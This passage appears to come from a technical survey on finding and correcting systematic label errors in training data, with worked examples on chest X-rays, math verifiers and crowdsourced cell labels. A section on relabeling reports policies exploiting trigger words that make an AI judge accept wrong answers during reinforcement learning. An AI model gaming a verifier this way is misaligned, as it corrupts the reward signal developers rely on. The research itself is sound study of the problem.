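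Agreement between labelers is better evidence that a label is correct when the labelers use different information. For example, if a radiologist doesn't mention an enlarged heart in a report, a program that reads the report and one that measures the heart on the X-ray are unlikely to make the same error. But two programs that read the report can both miss the enlarged heart, even if they interpret the text correctly.

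### Breaking results down by group

An overall error rate can hide large differences between groups. One verifier in Gupta and Joshi's survey rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter. For X-rays, developers could compare error rates across wards, types of film, hospitals and age groups.

This comparison still needs reliable labels within each group. In the intensive-care example, the model that copied the labeler would score perfectly on portable films if it were graded against the recorded labels. The share of images labeled as showing an enlarged heart could still hint at the error. If that share is lower in intensive care than elsewhere, although heart disease is probably more common there, someone should check a sample of those images.

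Someone also has to think of the right group and have the data to identify its members. Trying many groups creates false leads. At the usual 5% significance threshold, about two of every 40 groups compared will look unusual by chance.

### Automatic searches for wrong labels

Several programs search a dataset for labels that look wrong. Some train a model and flag examples whose recorded label gets a low probability. Others compare each example with the ones most similar to it and flag its label if it differs from theirs.

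In *AQuA*, Goswami, Sanil and colleagues (2023) tested four methods for finding label errors by adding errors to image, text, tabular and time-series data. The methods had more trouble with errors that depended on the example than with evenly spread ones. On pneumonia X-rays, the F1 of SimiFeat, which compares neighboring examples, fell from 0.75 with evenly spread errors to 0.72 with example-dependent ones. The F1 of a method that tracks how a network's predictions change during training fell from 0.75 to 0.68.

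A completely consistent error should be even harder to find. If the labeler misses every positive on portable films, the most similar films have the same wrong label, and a model trained on them will confidently predict it. Neither approach would then flag the label.

Knowledge from pretraining can help find labeling errors, because a pretrained model can recognize a favorable review even if some training labels are wrong. Chong and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained language models and flagged the held-out examples with the highest loss. This worked considerably better than an earlier method on real labeling errors in movie and product reviews. But crowd workers' mistakes were still harder to find than random ones, because their losses overlapped more with those of correct labels.

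### Tracing a mistake to its source

A developer who notices a model repeating a mistake may find it easier to locate the training examples that caused it. In *Influence Functions for Sequence Tagging Models*, Jain, Wallace and colleagues (2022) traced repeated mistakes to training examples in CoNLL, a collection of news stories in which people had labeled names as persons, places or organizations. The labelers often marked a soccer club as a place if its name contained a city.

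An influence function estimates how the loss on one example would change if another example had slightly more weight in training. For a training example k and a test example i,

influence = −gᵢ · H⁻¹gₖ

Here g is an example's gradient, which measures how its loss changes with each weight, and H measures how those gradients change with the weights. A positive result means training on k makes the model worse on i. If i is labeled correctly, k may be mislabeled. Calculating H for a large network takes too much computation, so the researchers left it out and used only the weights in the final layer.

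To test the method, they started with a corrected version of CoNLL. They relabeled city names as places in 20 of the 105 soccer stories and added random errors to 100 other stories. They ranked all the training stories by their influence on ten correctly labeled soccer stories. Ranking by influence found the altered soccer stories much faster than simpler methods, such as ranking by loss. For the random errors, it did slightly worse than those methods.

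In one collection of medical abstracts, crowd workers sometimes counted a dose as part of a treatment and sometimes didn't. Tracing the influence of individual words turned up training examples with conflicting dose labels for 97.9% of the test cases examined, while tracing the influence of whole abstracts did so for only 35.4%.

This method needs a few correct labels and a mistake that someone has already noticed. If soccer clubs are also labeled as places in the test set, the model's answers will look right and nobody will start the search. The method also requires labels that can be inspected, and its storage needs grow quickly with dataset size.

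### Changing an answer when the right verdict is known

We can prove some labeler errors without an expert. If we add a period after a correct numerical answer to a math problem, the answer is still correct, so a verifier that now rejects it has produced a false negative. If we instead add 1 to the number, the answer becomes wrong, so a verifier that accepts it has produced a false positive.

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) used 43 such changes to test four verifiers on 4,990 reference answers. The verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers that meant the same as the original. Two of the four were different settings of the same software, and they disagreed on 49.9% of these answers. In one of them, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the wrong rejections.

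One verifier failed to process 12.7% of the answers that were equivalent to the correct one, but accepted all the rest. It also accepted 16% of the answers that were off by one. Sorting these by the size of the correct answer showed that the verifier rejected all of them below 10,000 and accepted all of them at 10,000 or more, because it allowed a relative difference of 0.01%. A policy would have trouble exploiting this tolerance, since it would first need to get very close to the right number.

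Xin did not train any models, and real answers don't contain these changes equally often, so the rates don't predict how much damage the verifiers would do in training. The test also finds only the errors that its changes trigger.

The same idea works for other labelers. Showing an AI judge two answers in reverse order should not change which one it picks. Rewording a negative sentence in a radiology report should not change the label. But rewording cannot reveal an enlarged heart that the report never mentioned, so this method can find errors in how a labeler reads the report, but not omissions from the report itself.

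### Adjusting the loss for known error rates

Im and Grigas's result implies that systematic errors cannot, in general, be detected from the recorded labels alone, so correcting them usually requires outside information. With the confidence loss, that information comes from what the student model has already learned. Most other methods use reliable labels, sometimes only to estimate the labeler's error rates.

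If those rates are the same for every example, developers can change the loss so that the errors cancel out on average. Let ℓ₁ be the loss a prediction would get if the label were yes, and ℓ₀ the loss if it were no. The corrected losses are:

recorded yes: ((1 − ρ+) ℓ₁ − ρ− ℓ₀) / J

recorded no: ((1 − ρ−) ℓ₀ − ρ+ ℓ₁) / J

Suppose the labeler misses 20% of positives at random and makes no false positives, so J is 0.8. Each recorded yes gets a loss of 1.25ℓ₁ − 0.25ℓ₀, and each recorded no keeps its usual loss, ℓ₀. Among 100 similar positives, 80 are labeled yes and 20 are labeled no. Their losses add up to 100ℓ₁, the same total that correct labels would give.

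The correction fails if the same 20% of misses all fall on portable films. The positives on those films have only "no" labels, so their loss is still ℓ₀ and the model still learns to miss them. Positives on ordinary films get a correction they don't need, which pushes the model toward excessive confidence. Using a separate error rate for portable films doesn't solve this, because the formula divides by J, which is zero there.

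For rewards in reinforcement learning, the correction is simpler:

corrected reward = (recorded reward − ρ+) / J

If a verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of right ones, the corrected reward is 1.6 for an accepted answer and −0.4 for a rejected one. Right answers then average 1 and wrong ones 0. As J (one minus the two error rates) gets smaller, the corrected rewards get larger and noisier. GRPO's advantage calculation would cancel the correction, so developers have to apply it after that step.

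Gupta and Joshi review tests of this correction and of a variant that needs only the false-negative rate. Researchers estimated that rate during training by sending about 10% of rejected answers to a small second verifier. When the verifier's false negatives depended on an answer's format, the variant raised the trained model's score from 20.4 to 31.2. With a real rule-based verifier, the gains were 1.2 to 2.8 points. In another study, correcting for the errors of real reward models raised math scores by up to 6.7 points.

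The variant did not help when the answer key contained the model's own mistakes, even though it had the true error rates. According to the survey, neither version has been tested against false positives that the policy can learn to trigger.

### Relabeling the affected examples

Once developers know which group an error affects, they can replace that group's labels. Replacing only some of them may not be enough if the rest stay in the training data. Suppose the labeler misses every positive on 1,000 portable films, and experts relabel a random 200 of them. If the other 800 keep their old labels, about 80% of the positives are still mislabeled, and a model that learns the labels perfectly will still miss these patients. Leaving those 800 films out of training gives the model fewer portable films to learn from, but all of them have reliable labels.

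Researchers have tested repairs mainly on wrong answer keys and weak program tests. Gupta and Joshi found that rechecking the answers was the only remedy shown to work for wrong keys. They also report that repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the false positives in the short Python tasks that Zhang studied. Sampling 16 programs per task in advance was enough to predict where the faults would matter.

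Errors that a policy can exploit are harder to remove completely. In one surveyed study, researchers searched for words that made an AI judge accept wrong answers, then trained the judge to reject answers containing them. The average number of false positives during reinforcement learning fell from 655 to 42, and this training prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused. But a new search found other words that made the retrained judge accept 8.75% to 31% of wrong answers. Marking answers correctly only at occasional steps has a similar weakness, because the policy can keep using the trigger at the steps in between.

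### Combining many cheap labels with a few expert ones

Sometimes developers only need an accurate overall figure, such as the share of patients with an enlarged heart or a model's accuracy. They can get one by measuring the labeler's average error on a random sample and subtracting it:

corrected share = machine's share of yeses + (expert yeses − machine yeses) / sample size

Suppose a labeler records an enlarged heart in 12% of 100,000 X-rays, and experts check a random sample of 500. In that sample, they find that the labeler missed 45 enlarged hearts and recorded 5 that weren't there. It therefore undercounted by 40 in 500, or 8 percentage points. Adding this to the 12% gives a corrected estimate of 20%.

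This estimate has a standard error of about 1.4 points, compared with 1.8 for the 500 expert labels alone. To reach the same precision without the machine labels, experts would have to check about 850 X-rays. The method works for any pattern of errors as long as the sample is random, but it corrects only the average. It doesn't show which of the other 99,500 labels are wrong, so it cannot produce a better training set.

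Epping and colleagues did correct individual labels in a second experiment, with 290 people on a crowdsourcing app. About half of them estimated the chance that each white blood cell was cancerous, and the others answered yes or no. Of the cells they had to label, 20% were cancerous. The app mixed in other cells whose correct answers it already knew. The researchers used those answers to adjust each probability p to a new value q:

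ln(q / (1 − q)) = α ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

α and β are chosen to fit the known answers. For example, if α is 1 and β is 1.1, a probability of 40% becomes 67%. The researchers first adjusted each person's probabilities separately, then averaged nine adjusted probabilities per image and adjusted that average.

The results below are for participants who saw 20% cancerous cells among the images with known answers too.

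| Labels | Cancerous cells missed |
|---|---|
| Share of nine yes-or-no answers | 28% |
| Average of nine individually adjusted probabilities | About 55% |
| The same average, adjusted again | About 9% |

Adjusting each person's probabilities still left the averages too low. For instance, about 75% of the images with an average between 29% and 43% showed cancerous cells. The second adjustment moved many of these above 50%, and the false-positive rate was still only about 3%. Image networks trained on the final labels also missed fewer cancerous cells than networks trained on the other labels from these participants.

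This experiment tested the participants' shared tendency to underestimate the chance of something rare. The same curve applied to every image, so it could not fix an error that affected only one kind of cell. VisualCheXbert's final regression is more flexible because it can change the label for one finding depending on the others in the report. The known answers also covered 232 different images, nearly as many as the 300 that needed labels, so the experiment doesn't show how small the expert set can be.
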